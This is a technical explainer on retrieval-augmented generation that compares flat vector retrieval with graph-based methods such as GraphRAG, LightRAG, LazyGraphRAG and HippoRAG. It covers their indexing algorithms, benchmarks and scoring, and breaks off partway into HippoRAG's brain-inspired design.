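# Graph-based retrieval for language models: how GraphRAG and HippoRAG work, and whether they improve factual question answering

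## Retrieval-augmented generation and how it is tested

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer using both that text and what it learned in training. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), in which Lewis, Perez and colleagues joined a search index of Wikipedia to a text-generating model and trained the two together. Most systems now skip the joint training and paste the retrieved text into the prompt of an existing model.

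Language models need retrieval mainly for obscure facts. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 on 4,000 questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get few visits. Without retrieved documents, it answered 19% correctly. A far smaller model did better when given one relevant paragraph.

Since 2024, methods known as graph-based retrieval have added a step before the search, in which a language model converts the whole collection into a network of people, places and things and the relations between them. GraphRAG, from Microsoft, uses the network to write summaries, while HippoRAG, from Ohio State University, uses it to find passages. Building the network takes more computation than building an ordinary index, so it is worthwhile only if the answers improve.

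### The flat pipeline

The ordinary method, flat vector retrieval, starts by cutting every document into passages of a fixed length, regardless of where the breaks fall. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 blocks of 100 words. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, used passages of about 256 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

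An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding (768 numbers in Karpukhin and colleagues' system). Developers train the model on questions paired with passages that answer them, moving the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. As a result, texts with similar meanings end up with embeddings that are close together. All of this happens once, before users ask any questions.

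When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and compares its vector *q* with every stored passage vector *p*, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their direction affects the score. With two numbers per vector instead of 768, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while a passage at (−4, 3) scores 0. The system sorts the passages by score and passes the top *k* to the language model that writes the answer, called the reader. Han and colleagues set *k* to 10, which gives the reader about 2,500 tokens of text.

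Retrieval is "flat" when it scores each passage against the question independently of all other passages. This lets the system compute all the passage vectors in advance and search millions of them quickly, but it also causes the problem that graph-based retrieval is meant to solve.

### Three kinds of question

"In what city was I.P. Paul born?" is a single-hop question because one passage about Paul is enough to answer it (Thrissur, India). Flat retrieval works well for such questions because the passage and the question are about the same subject.

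"What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" is a multi-hop question because answering it takes two passages. The passage about Hort gives his birthplace as Montebello, New York, and a passage about Montebello, which never mentions Hort, places the village in Rockland County. In *From RAG to Memory*, the paper on the second version of HippoRAG, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran the question through NV-Embed-v2, a strong embedding model. The model ranked the passage about Hort first, followed by passages about Horton Park in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and the English county of Hertfordshire. The researchers chose the example to show flat retrieval failing, and the failure is understandable because nothing in the question points to Montebello.

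Not every question that needs two passages causes this problem. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" Answering it takes dates from two passages, but the question names both men, so a single search has a fair chance of finding both passages. The hard questions are those whose passages are linked by an entity the question doesn't name, such as Montebello, which *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) calls a bridge entity.

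A whole-corpus question asks about a collection of documents as a whole, such as "What were the main themes in three months of news?" No single passage contains the answer. The 609 news articles collected for *MultiHop-RAG* (Tang and Yang, 2024) come to roughly 4,900 passages of 256 tokens, so a system that retrieves only the ten passages most similar to the question leaves out nearly all of the text.

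### Better search without a graph

Developers have several ways to strengthen flat retrieval, and a fair comparison with a graph should include them. The oldest is keyword search, for which the standard formula is BM25:

$$\text{BM25}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,p)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,p)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|p|}{L}\right)}$$

*f(t, p)* is the number of times the question word *t* occurs in the passage, |*p*| is the passage's length and *L* is the average passage length. IDF is a weight that is high for rare words. The constant *k₁* sets how quickly repetitions stop adding to the score, and *b* sets how much the formula penalizes long passages. BM25 works well for exact names but doesn't match synonyms. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings when the relevant passage uses the word "villain".

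The embedding model in "Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering" put a passage containing the answer among the first 20 for 78.4% of real search queries, against 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, where people wrote each question while looking at the paragraph that answers it, BM25 did better, at 68.8% to 63.2%, probably because the questions reused the paragraph's words. Many systems add the two scores, which helped on some of the paper's datasets and slightly hurt on others.

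Reranking adds a slower, more careful scoring step after retrieval. A cross-encoder model takes the question and one passage together and scores the pair. The system cannot compute these scores before it receives the question, so it runs the cross-encoder only on a shortlist of passages. Han and colleagues retrieve 20 passages by embedding and keep the best 10 after reranking.

Iterative retrieval tries to find the bridge entity directly. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) introduces IRCoT, in which a language model alternates between writing one sentence of reasoning and searching with that sentence. The paper's example question is in which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. The first search finds the page on the ride, which does not give the country. The model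 then writes that Mack Rides made it, and searching with that sentence retrieves text about the company. The loop stops when the model writes an answer or after eight rounds.

On three sets of multi-hop questions, IRCoT, using GPT-3 to write the reasoning and BM25 to search, found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single search did. It requires a model call and a search for every round of every question. IRCoT is therefore an alternative to graph-based retrieval even for multi-hop questions.

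### Text as a graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Its nodes are entities or phrases, its edges are relations between them, and its smallest unit is the triple: subject, relation, object. People maintain large ones by hand, such as Wikidata, the structured companion to Wikipedia. An arbitrary pile of documents comes with no such graph, and graph-based retrieval makes one by open information extraction, in which a language model lists the triples it finds in each passage without a fixed list of permitted relations. Take this sentence: "Erik Hort, an American soccer player, was born on February 16, 1987 in Montebello, New York." From a passage with this content, the model behind HippoRAG's second version extracted five triples:

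- (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello)
- (Erik Hort, born in, New York)
- (Erik Hort, born on, February 16, 1987)
- (Erik Hort, is a, American)
- (Erik Hort, is a, soccer player)

Something has already gone missing. The sentence puts Montebello in New York, and no triple does.

The passage about Montebello would yield something like (Montebello, located in, Rockland County). Both triples contain the node Montebello, so a path runs from Hort to the county, and a search that follows edges can reach the second passage in a single search. Joining facts across passages in this way is the first expected benefit of graph-based retrieval. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *HippoRAG*, expect even step-by-step search to struggle to find a Stanford professor who works on Alzheimer's disease when no passage mentions both facts. Thousands of people may fit either half of the description, but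 in the graph the right person is a node linked to both Stanford and Alzheimer's.

Graph-based retrieval is also meant to help with questions about a whole corpus. A graph has clusters of closely linked nodes, and a language model can summarize each cluster in advance. GraphRAG answers broad questions from those summaries instead of from a few passages.

### The test questions

Seven sets of questions recur in the evidence. Two are single-hop, four are multi-hop and one is mixed.

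- Natural Questions (single-hop): real Google queries, with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia articles.
- PopQA (single-hop): about 14,000 questions that Mallen and colleagues generated from Wikidata triples, many of them about little-known subjects.
- HotpotQA (multi-hop): 112,779 questions by crowd workers, who wrote each one from a pair of Wikipedia paragraphs.
- MuSiQue (multi-hop): about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, which Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, composed by chaining single-hop questions.
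- 2WikiMultiHopQA (multi-hop): 192,606 questions that Ho and colleagues generated from templates, Wikidata triples and Wikipedia summaries.
- MultiHop-RAG (multi-hop): 2,556 questions that GPT-4 wrote about Tang and Yang's news articles, 301 of them with no answer in the collection.
- NovelQA (mixed): questions of 21 types about novels, some on a single detail and some needing several parts of the book.

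Questions labelled "multi-hop" vary greatly in difficulty. Trivedi and colleagues point to a HotpotQA question that asks which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. A system is meant to work out first that the author is Kurt Vonnegut, but it can skip that step because the accompanying paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel.

The MuSiQue paper uses probabilities to show when a model does better by skipping steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes a chain of *k* steps with probability at most *pᵏ*. If it can guess the last step alone with probability *r*, skipping the earlier steps works better whenever *r* is greater than *pᵏ*. At *p* = 0.8 and two hops, that means any *r* above 0.64. To prevent this, the paper deletes the earlier answer from each later sub-question and discards the question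 if a trained model can still solve it. This makes MuSiQue the more trustworthy test of whether a model can combine facts.

2WikiMultiHopQA is biased toward graph-based retrieval. Many of its questions were made by following two linked triples in a knowledge graph, and a graph index answers them in nearly the same way. According to the HippoRAG paper, the dataset's focus on entities suits its method particularly well. A large improvement on this dataset is therefore weaker evidence for graph-based retrieval than a small improvement on MuSiQue.

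The size of the searched collection also matters. For each of their three multi-hop sets, the HippoRAG developers drew 1,000 questions and searched only the passages that came with them. For MuSiQue that meant 11,656 passages, compared with the 21 million that Karpukhin and colleagues searched. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When to Use Graphs in RAG* that these sets mostly test finding scattered facts and rarely test synthesis, where a graph should be strongest.

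### Scoring

Recall@*k* measures the search alone, as the share of the needed passages that appear among the first *k* retrieved. The Erik Hort question needs two passages, and NV-Embed-v2 had one of them in its first three, so its recall@3 for that question is one half. Researchers average this over all questions.

Two other measures grade the answer. Exact match gives full marks if the answer is the same as the reference and nothing otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. With precision *P* the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, and recall *R* the share of the reference's words that are in the answer,

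$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

which papers usually multiply by 100. MuSiQue asks "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", and the reference answer is "pound sterling". Suppose the reader writes "British pound sterling". Two of its three words are in the reference, so *P* = 2/3. Both reference words are present, so *R* = 1. F1 is then (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, or 80, while exact match gives 0. The wrong answer "Egyptian pound" gets *P* = *R* = 1/2 and an F1 of 50, and the correct answer "GBP" gets 0. Over a thousand questions such accidents partly cancel out, but a system that writes longer answers can lose points without being wrong more often.

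Better retrieval often improves answers much less than expected, because the language model may not need the retrieved passages. In the 2025 tests by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B scored an F1 of 54.9 on Natural Questions with no documents. Adding passages retrieved by BM25, which had a recall@5 of 56.1, raised F1 to 59.0. NV-Embed-v2 had a recall@5 of 75.4, 19 points higher than BM25, but raised F1 only to 61.9. On PopQA, where the model could answer less from training, BM25 raised F1 from 32.5 to 49.9.

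On a fourth dataset, IIRC, Khot and colleagues found that IRCoT improved GPT-3's retrieval by 21 points but did not improve its answers. They suspect that GPT-3 had already learned the relevant facts. The original RAG system of Lewis and colleagues also answered 11.8% of Natural Questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

Mallen and colleagues found that retrieved text sometimes misled large models on questions about popular subjects that the models would otherwise have answered correctly. Average recall does not measure whether a system found every passage a question requires. A system that finds three of the four passages needed for a four-hop question scores 75%, but the language model may still be unable to answer it.

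Some systems can be scored only on their answers. GraphRAG, for example, does not return a ranked list of passages, so Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues left it out of their recall comparison and reported only its exact match and F1 scores. Those two scores don't work for questions about a whole corpus, which have no single correct answer, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge which of two answers is better.

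## GraphRAG and other indexes built from summaries

A language model that receives ten passages cannot report the main themes of a collection of several thousand. Some systems address this by having a language model summarize the whole collection in advance, then storing and searching the summaries. They differ mainly in how they choose which pieces of text to summarize together.

### RAPTOR: a tree of summaries

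"How did Cinderella reach her happy ending?" is the example that Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *RAPTOR*, use to explain what flat retrieval misses. The answer runs through the whole tale, so no handful of short passages contains it. Their system has no entities and no relations. It builds its index in five steps:

1. Cut the text into passages of about 100 tokens, moving any sentence that would cross the limit whole into the next passage.
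2. Compute an embedding for each passage.
3. Group passages with similar embeddings into clusters.
4. Have a language model (GPT-3.5 in the experiments) write a summary of each cluster.
5. Embed the summaries and repeat from step 3, treating them as passages, until no further clustering is possible.

The result is a tree with the original passages at the bottom and the broadest summaries at the top. Because the clusters depend on meaning rather than position, a passage from the second chapter of a novel can share a summary with one from the thirtieth.

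One passage can also belong to several clusters and so contribute to several summaries. RAPTOR does this with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the embeddings as points drawn from overlapping bell-shaped clouds and calculates how likely each point is to have come from each cloud. To choose the number of clouds, the program looks for the lowest value of the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{BIC}=k\ln N-2\ln\hat{L}$$

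Here *N* is the number of passages, *k* is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and *L̂* measures how well the model fits the data. Adding clouds improves the fit, which lowers the second term, but it also adds parameters, which raises the first.

Sarthi and colleagues tried two ways of searching the tree. Tree traversal picks the top-level summaries most similar to the question, then the most similar of the nodes beneath them, and so on down to the passages. Collapsed-tree search scores every summary and passage against the question, regardless of level, and takes the highest-scoring ones until it reaches a token limit. On 20 documents from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, collapsed-tree search consistently did better. The researchers attribute this to tree traversal always returning the same proportion of summary to detail, whatever the question. They settled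 on a limit of 2,000 tokens, or about 20 nodes.

Sarthi and colleagues found minor hallucinations in about 4% of their summaries, but these errors did not spread to higher-level summaries and had no discernible effect on answers. The index also keeps the original passages, so details that a summary leaves out can still be retrieved.

With collapsed-tree search, RAPTOR is flat retrieval over the original passages plus their summaries. The summaries should help much more with questions about themes than with questions that depend on a bridge entity. A summary could connect Erik Hort to Rockland County only if the passage about Hort, a soccer player, and the passage about the village of Montebello were in the same cluster, which is unlikely because RAPTOR clusters by similarity.

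### GraphRAG: extracting entities, relationships and claims

GraphRAG groups text by recorded relationships instead of by similarity. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a language model reads every passage and lists the entities in it, with a name, type and short description for each. The model then lists the pairs of entities that are clearly related, describes each relationship and scores its strength. It can also extract claims, which are factual statements about the entities, such as dates and events.

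Long passages need fewer model calls, but in a test on HotpotQA text, GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many entity references from 600-token passages as from 2,400-token ones. Edge and colleagues therefore used 600-token passages, with an overlap of 100 tokens between neighbouring passages. Their program also shows the model its own list and asks whether it missed anything. If the model says yes, the program tells it that it missed many entities and asks for the rest.

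The paper's example is a four-sentence news passage about an invented chipmaker, NeoChip. The table compares the content of each sentence with what Edge and colleagues list as the model's output.

| In the passage | In the extracted data |
|---|---|
| NeoChip's shares surged in their first week on the NewTech Exchange | Two claims, one about the surge and one about the listing |
| Analysts warn that the debut may not reflect trends for other technology companies going public | Nothing |
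| Quantum Systems acquired NeoChip, until then a private company, in 2016 | Two entities, and a relationship in which Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until it went public |
| NeoChip makes low-power processors for wearables and other connected devices | The description of NeoChip |

The extraction omits the analysts' warning, the only sentence that advises caution, and adds an end date for the ownership that the passage does not give. The passage would read the same if Quantum Systems had sold NeoChip to someone else in 2019 or kept most of the shares after the listing. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that extracted relationships and claims may not be explicit in the text, and they regard extraction as a form of summarizing. For a factual question such as "Who owned NeoChip in 2020?", the graph gives a definite answer that the source does not support.

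The prompt also limits what the model extracts. The default prompt asks for named entities such as people, places and organizations, so a dosage or a legal test may never become a node. Edge and colleagues recommend specialized examples for fields like medicine and law. Extracting claims is optional in Microsoft's current software, and in the NeoChip example the rise in the share price is recorded only as a claim.

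### Merging duplicates

The same entity usually appears in many passages, so the program has to merge these appearances into one node. In the experiments by Edge and colleagues, two entities merge only if their names match exactly. A language model then combines the descriptions of each entity into one summary, and does the same for each relationship. An edge's weight is the number of times its relationship was extracted, so if nine passages produce a relationship between NeoChip and Quantum Systems, the edge has a weight of nine.

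Exact matching can create duplicate nodes. The NeoChip passage mentions the abbreviation NC, and an article that used only "NC" would create a second node for the same company. Edge and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because duplicates usually land in the same cluster and the model summarizes them together. That is reasonable when the two nodes share neighbours, but shared clusters don't help a search that starts from one of the nodes and follows its edges.

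Merging two entities by mistake is harder to undo than splitting one entity across several nodes. If two different firms are called Quantum Systems, the program gives them one node, and the model blends their histories into a single description that no later step separates.

Edge weights measure how often the collection repeats a relationship, not how reliable that relationship is. For example, a news agency story that nine newspapers reprint would add nine to a weight.

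### Finding communities

GraphRAG next divides the graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest of the graph. A common measure of a good division is modularity, which compares the edges inside each community with the number that chance would produce:

$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\gamma\left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

*L_c* is the number of edges inside community *c*, and *m* is the number of edges in the whole graph. *K_c* is the sum of the degrees of the community's nodes, where a node's degree is the number of edges attached to it. The squared term is the expected share of edges inside the community if the graph were rewired at random without changing any node's degree. The resolution *γ* is normally 1, and raising it produces more and smaller communities. In a weighted graph, sums of edge weights replace the counts.

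Take two triangles joined by a single edge, which makes six nodes and seven edges. Each triangle has three internal edges. Two of its nodes have degree 2 and the one at the join has degree 3, so *K_c* is 7. If each triangle is a community,

$$Q=2\times\left[\frac{3}{7}-\left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right]=2\times(0.429-0.25)\approx0.36$$

Making each triangle its own community scores higher than either alternative. Putting all six nodes in one community scores 1 − 1 = 0, and moving one of the joining nodes into the other triangle's community, which leaves communities of two and four nodes, scores only about 0.12.

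No known method quickly finds the best division of a large graph, so programs search for a good one step by step. GraphRAG uses the Leiden algorithm, which *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) introduced to fix a fault in an older method, Louvain. Both start with every node in its own community, which scores about −0.17 for the two triangles, and then move nodes one at a time to whichever community raises the score most. When no move raises the score, Louvain turns each community into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph.

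Louvain can leave a community disconnected when a node that links two parts of it moves to another community. Moving any one of the remaining nodes may not improve the partition's quality score, so the two parts stay together with no path between them. Louvain then merges them into a single node and can no longer split them. In their experiments, Traag and colleagues found that up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected. The Leiden algorithm adds a refinement phase before the merging, which splits each community into well-connected parts. These parts become the nodes of the smaller graph, so later rounds can separate them. Traag and colleagues prove that every community Leiden returns is connected.

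This matters for GraphRAG because a disconnected community would make the language model summarize two unrelated topics as one. Optimizing modularity can still hide small communities inside larger ones, a known problem called the resolution limit. GraphRAG partly makes up for this by running the algorithm again inside each community, and inside each part it finds, until nothing divides further. The algorithm also visits nodes in random order and makes some merges at random, so two runs on the same documents can produce different communities and summaries unless the program fixes the random seed.

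GraphRAG puts each node in exactly one community at each level of its hierarchy, while RAPTOR can put a passage in several clusters. A singer who appears in both music news and football news therefore has to be grouped with one or the other.

### Writing the community summaries

A language model then writes a report on each community, starting with the smallest. Edge and colleagues limited the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) to 8,000 tokens, although it could accept 128,000. In a preliminary test, flat retrieval had given more comprehensive answers with 8,000 tokens than with 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000, so they used that limit throughout.

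When the descriptions in one of the smallest communities do not all fit in the model's context window, the program ranks the community's edges by the combined degree of the two nodes they join. Starting with the highest-ranked edge, it adds the descriptions of both nodes, the description of the edge and any related claims, until the window is full. In the triangle example, the two edges that touch the joining node have a combined degree of 5 and the third has 4, so the third edge would be left out first.

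The rule therefore favours prominent entities, which makes sense for a report on main themes. It is less suitable for factual questions, because language models most need retrieval for obscure facts, and those tend to be attached to nodes with few edges.

The program treats a larger community like the smallest ones if all its descriptions fit. If they don't, it replaces the descriptions of whole sub-communities with the summaries already written for them, starting with the sub-community whose descriptions are longest, until the total fits. For example, suppose a community has three sub-communities whose descriptions take 6,000, 3,000 and 1,500 tokens, and the total of 10,500 is too long. Replacing the descriptions of the first with its 1,000-token summary reduces the total to 5,500, which fits, so the two smaller ones keep their full descriptions and the largest is included only as a summary.

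Community summaries can leave out relationships between communities. The edge that joins the two triangles lies inside neither of them, so neither summary includes it, although the descriptions of the nodes at its ends may mention the same fact. A higher-level summary can include the edge if one larger community contains both triangles, but there is no such summary if the split is already at the top level. Modularity favors splits that leave few edges between communities. Multi-hop questions often depend on those few edges, which link otherwise separate parts of the collection.

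### Global search

Global search answers whole-corpus questions from the community summaries alone. The user or the software first chooses a level of the hierarchy, and the search then runs in three steps:

1. The program shuffles all the summaries at that level and packs them into batches of a fixed size. Shuffling spreads the relevant material across batches, so that no single window holds too much of it.
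2. For each batch, the language model writes a partial answer and rates how helpful it is from 0 to 100. The program discards answers rated 0.
3. The program sorts the remaining partial answers by rating and adds them to a new context window until it is full. The model writes the final answer from these.

In current versions of GraphRAG, the model breaks each partial answer into a list of points and rates each point separately, according to *Global Search*, a page of Microsoft's documentation for the software. An option, off by default, lets the model add general knowledge from outside the documents, but Microsoft warns that this may increase hallucinations.

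The ratings can be unreliable. The model rates each batch without seeing the others, so a 70 from one batch may mean something different from a 70 from another. An answer that is useful only in combination with another can also get a 0. For the question about the county of Erik Hort's birthplace, one batch might include a summary covering Montebello but nothing about Hort. The model would then have no reason to think Montebello relevant, and global search would probably drop that batch's answer in the second step, before it could be combined with the fact about Hort.

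Edge and colleagues tested four levels of communities, from C0, the broadest, to C3, the most detailed. If a community has no sub-communities, the program reuses it at the levels below, so each level covers the whole graph. They used two text collections, transcripts of a technology podcast and the news articles from MultiHop-RAG.

| | Podcast transcripts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| C0 summaries | 34 | 55 |
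| C1 summaries | 367 | 555 |
| C2 summaries | 969 | 1,797 |
| C3 summaries | 1,310 | 2,142 |
| Original passages | 1,669 | 3,197 |

The news graph had 15,754 entities. If the 55 summaries at C0 cover all of them, each covers about 286 entities on average, and an 8,000-token window leaves about 28 tokens per entity. A C0 summary can name themes and leading figures but has to omit most specific facts. C3 has two summaries for every three passages, which keeps much more detail but gives the model much more to read. TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026) argue in *TRIAGE* that whole-community summaries are verbose and redundant when only a small part of a community is relevant to the question.

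Microsoft later added a way for *GraphRAG* to avoid reading every summary at one level, described in a November 2024 post on dynamic community selection. The search starts at the top of the hierarchy and has a cheap model rate whether each summary is relevant. If it is, the search moves down to that community's parts, and if not, it drops the whole branch. In a test on Associated Press articles, about 470 summaries per question reached the answering steps, compared with about 1,500 in the ordinary search. However, the search may miss the answer to a factual question if the top-level summary leaves out the relevant detail, because it can then drop the branch containing that detail.

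In a global search, a fact that reaches the final answer has usually been rewritten by a language model at least five times: in the extracted description, the merged description, the community summary, the partial answer and the final answer. In flat retrieval, the model answers from the original passage.

### Local search

Microsoft's software has a second method, local search, for questions about particular entities. Edge and colleagues did not test it. They compared global search with flat retrieval, and a model judge mostly preferred GraphRAG's answers for their coverage. They mention matching questions to parts of the graph by embedding only as future work.

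The search embeds the question and compares it with the embedding of every entity's description, according to Bertelsmann's code walkthrough, *How Microsoft GraphRAG Works Step by Step*. The best matches serve as entry points to the graph. From there, according to Microsoft's *Local Search*, the program collects neighbouring entities, relationships, claims, summaries of the communities involved, and the original passages the entities came from. It ranks the items within each kind of material, keeps what fits in one context window, and passes it to the language model that writes the answer.

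Local search could plausibly answer the Erik Hort question. Hort's node should be among the best matches, and it is linked to Montebello. Montebello's description combines what the model extracted about the village from every passage, so it may well mention Rockland County. A well-connected entity has far more neighbours than fit in the context window, so whether that description reaches the reader depends on the ranking.

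The original passages are an important safeguard against errors and omissions in the extracted data. Someone who asks local search about NeoChip's ownership may get the news passage along with the extracted relationship, and a careful reader could notice that the passage gives no end date. Local search can also return the analysts' warning, which the extraction dropped. But it finds passages only through entities. If the model failed to extract an entity, or the entity's description gives no hint of what the question is about, local search can't reach a passage that an ordinary vector index might have found.

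### LightRAG: two kinds of keyword

LightRAG, which appeared later in 2024, builds its graph the way GraphRAG does, according to *PathRAG* (2025). It drops the community summaries and changes the search. A language model reads the question and writes two lists of keywords, one for specific things and one for broader themes. A question about how NeoChip's owners gained from its stock market debut might produce "NeoChip" for the first list and "company ownership" and "stock market listing" for the second.

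The program looks up the specific keywords in an index of entities. According to TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues, it compares each keyword's embedding with every entity's embedding by cosine similarity, keeps a fixed number of the closest entities for each keyword, and pools the results. It looks up the broad keywords in a similar index of relationships, each with its own embedding. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) describes how the program then adds the graph neighbours of everything it has found, cuts the list to a token budget, traces the surviving entities and relationships back to their source passages, and gives the entities, relationships and passages to the reader model.

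An index without community summaries is cheaper to build, and adding documents does not require rewriting old reports. In GraphRAG, new documents may change the communities so much that the program has to recompute a large part of the index. Microsoft tried to reduce this problem with an update command, announced in *Moving to GraphRAG 1.0*.

LightRAG still has the extraction errors, though, and it also retrieves all the immediate neighbours of each matched entity, most of which have nothing to do with the question. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues warn that these irrelevant neighbours can mislead the language model answering the question. PathRAG tries to remove them by keeping only the paths that connect the matched entities to one another, but its search is slower and it may miss an answer that needs a wider neighbourhood.

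Questions about a whole collection pose a different difficulty for LightRAG, which looks only near its keywords. A question such as "What are the main themes?" contains nothing specific to look for, so the model has to guess the themes before it can search for them. GraphRAG's global search instead reads a summary of every part of the graph.

### LazyGraphRAG: reading after the question

All these systems have a language model process the documents before anyone knows the questions. Microsoft's *LazyGraphRAG*, announced in November 2024, postpones every model call until someone asks a question. Its index contains no descriptions or summaries. Ordinary language-processing software builds it by picking out noun phrases and linking those that occur together, and a clustering step then finds nested communities.

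The work begins with the question, which a language model splits into three to five narrower ones. For each of these, the program does the following:

1. It ranks the passages by embedding similarity, then ranks the communities by how well their best passages scored.
2. Going through the communities in that order, it has a language model test whether the top untested passages are relevant.
3. When several communities in a row yield nothing, it moves down into the parts of the communities that did yield something.
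4. It stops when no relevant communities remain or when it has used up its share of a fixed budget of tests.

If the budget is 500 tests and there are five narrower questions, each question gets 100 tests. The model then extracts claims relevant to the question from groups of related passages. The program ranks these claims and keeps the highest-ranked ones that fit in the context window, and the model uses them to write its answer.

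The change of order affects accuracy as well as cost. GraphRAG's model had to select the important facts about NeoChip before anyone asked a question, and it left out the analysts' warning. LazyGraphRAG's model would read the original sentence together with the question, so an investor asking about risks would be more likely to get the warning. Extraction can still distort a claim, but the error wouldn't pass through a chain of earlier summaries.

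The first ranking becomes the weak point, since it relies on the same embeddings as flat retrieval. The communities can lead the search to passages that do not resemble the question, as long as another passage in the same community does. If none ranks highly, the budget may run out before the search reaches that community. The cost also shifts to query time, because each new question requires its own relevance tests, so the method suits a rarely queried collection better than a heavily used one.

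### What the software offers in 2026

Microsoft's open-source GraphRAG package had reached version 3.1.0 by June 2026. Its package page describes the code as a demonstration, not an officially supported product, and recommends adjusting the prompts to the user's own documents because the defaults may not give the best results.

Microsoft's *Indexing Methods* lists two ways to build the index. Standard GraphRAG, the default, is the pipeline described above. FastGraphRAG is a compromise between that pipeline and the lazy approach. It finds entities as noun phrases, links two of them when they occur in the same passage, and calls a language model only to write the community summaries, which are based on the original text. Microsoft recommends passages of 50 to 100 tokens for this method, so that entities sharing a passage are more likely to be related. In the NeoChip example, "market analysts"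 could become a node, and the model could read the warning when writing the summary. The graph would link NeoChip to Quantum Systems without recording that one had bought the other. Microsoft calls this graph noisier and suggests the fast method mainly for summary questions through global search. The method's default phrase finder works best on English.

For answering questions, Microsoft's *Query Engine* listed four search modes in April 2026, along with a tool that suggests follow-up questions:

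| Mode | What the reader works from |
|---|---|
| Global search | The highest-rated points drawn from all community summaries at one level |
| Local search | Entities near the question, with their relationships, summaries and source passages |
| DRIFT search | Answers to a series of local searches that begin from a few community summaries |
| Basic search | The top *k* passages from flat vector retrieval |

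DRIFT search came from Uncharted, a research collaborator of Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *Introducing DRIFT Search*. It compares the question with the community summaries and uses the closest ones to write a rough first answer and a set of follow-up questions. Local searches then answer those questions and generate new ones, and the program ranks the resulting questions and answers by relevance, according to Microsoft's *DRIFT Search*. An error in the first answer can therefore mislead the later searches, although local search does retrieve the original passages.

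LazyGraphRAG appears in neither list. According to the *GraphRAG* project page, Microsoft offers it through Microsoft Discovery, a commercial platform for scientific research. In June 2025 Microsoft also announced it as part of a preview for Azure Local, its cloud software for customers' own hardware. If a researcher installs the open package in 2026 and reports a score for "GraphRAG", the score could be for local, global or DRIFT search, and it may also depend on the indexing method, the community level and the prompts.

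## HippoRAG and HippoRAG 2

Like GraphRAG, HippoRAG has a language model turn the documents into a graph. But HippoRAG uses the graph only to find passages, which it gives in their original wording to the model that answers the question. In most of GraphRAG's search modes, that model works at least partly from text that a language model wrote in advance. HippoRAG's design is based on a theory of how the brain retrieves memories.

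### The hippocampus as an index

The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, handles much of seeing, hearing and thinking. The hippocampus is a small structure deep inside the brain, and people with damage to the region around it have great difficulty forming new memories of their own lives. In 1986 Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna proposed that the two play different roles in memory. As Tanaka and McHugh (2018) describe the theory in *The Hippocampal Engram as a Memory Index*, an experience activates a pattern of cells across the neocortex, which strengthens connections in the hippocampus. Later, a fragment of the experience is enough to reactivate those connections, which then recreate the original pattern in the neocortex. For example, a few bars of a song might bring back the room where someone first heard it and the people who were there.

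In this theory, the hippocampus holds an index to memories stored in the neocortex. Goode, Tanaka and colleagues (2020), in *An Integrated Index*, compare the index to a web search engine, which finds a page from a few keywords.

Experiments on mice partly support the idea. Researchers labelled the hippocampal cells that were active while mice learned to fear a chamber. When they switched those cells on with light in a safe chamber, the mice froze. In another experiment, switching such cells off reduced both the fear and the reactivation of labelled cells elsewhere in the brain. Goode and colleagues add that nobody had yet formally shown how the hippocampus coordinates this reactivation. Teyler and Rudy (2007), in *The hippocampal indexing theory and episodic memory*, concluded that the theory had "aged very well", though Teyler was reviewing his own theory.

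Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues took two functions from the theory. Pattern separation keeps the records of different experiences distinct, and pattern completion recovers a whole memory from a part of it. They assigned a piece of software to each of three brain areas:

| Brain area | Part of HippoRAG | When building the index | When a question arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | Language model | Extracts triples from passages | Picks out the entities in the question |
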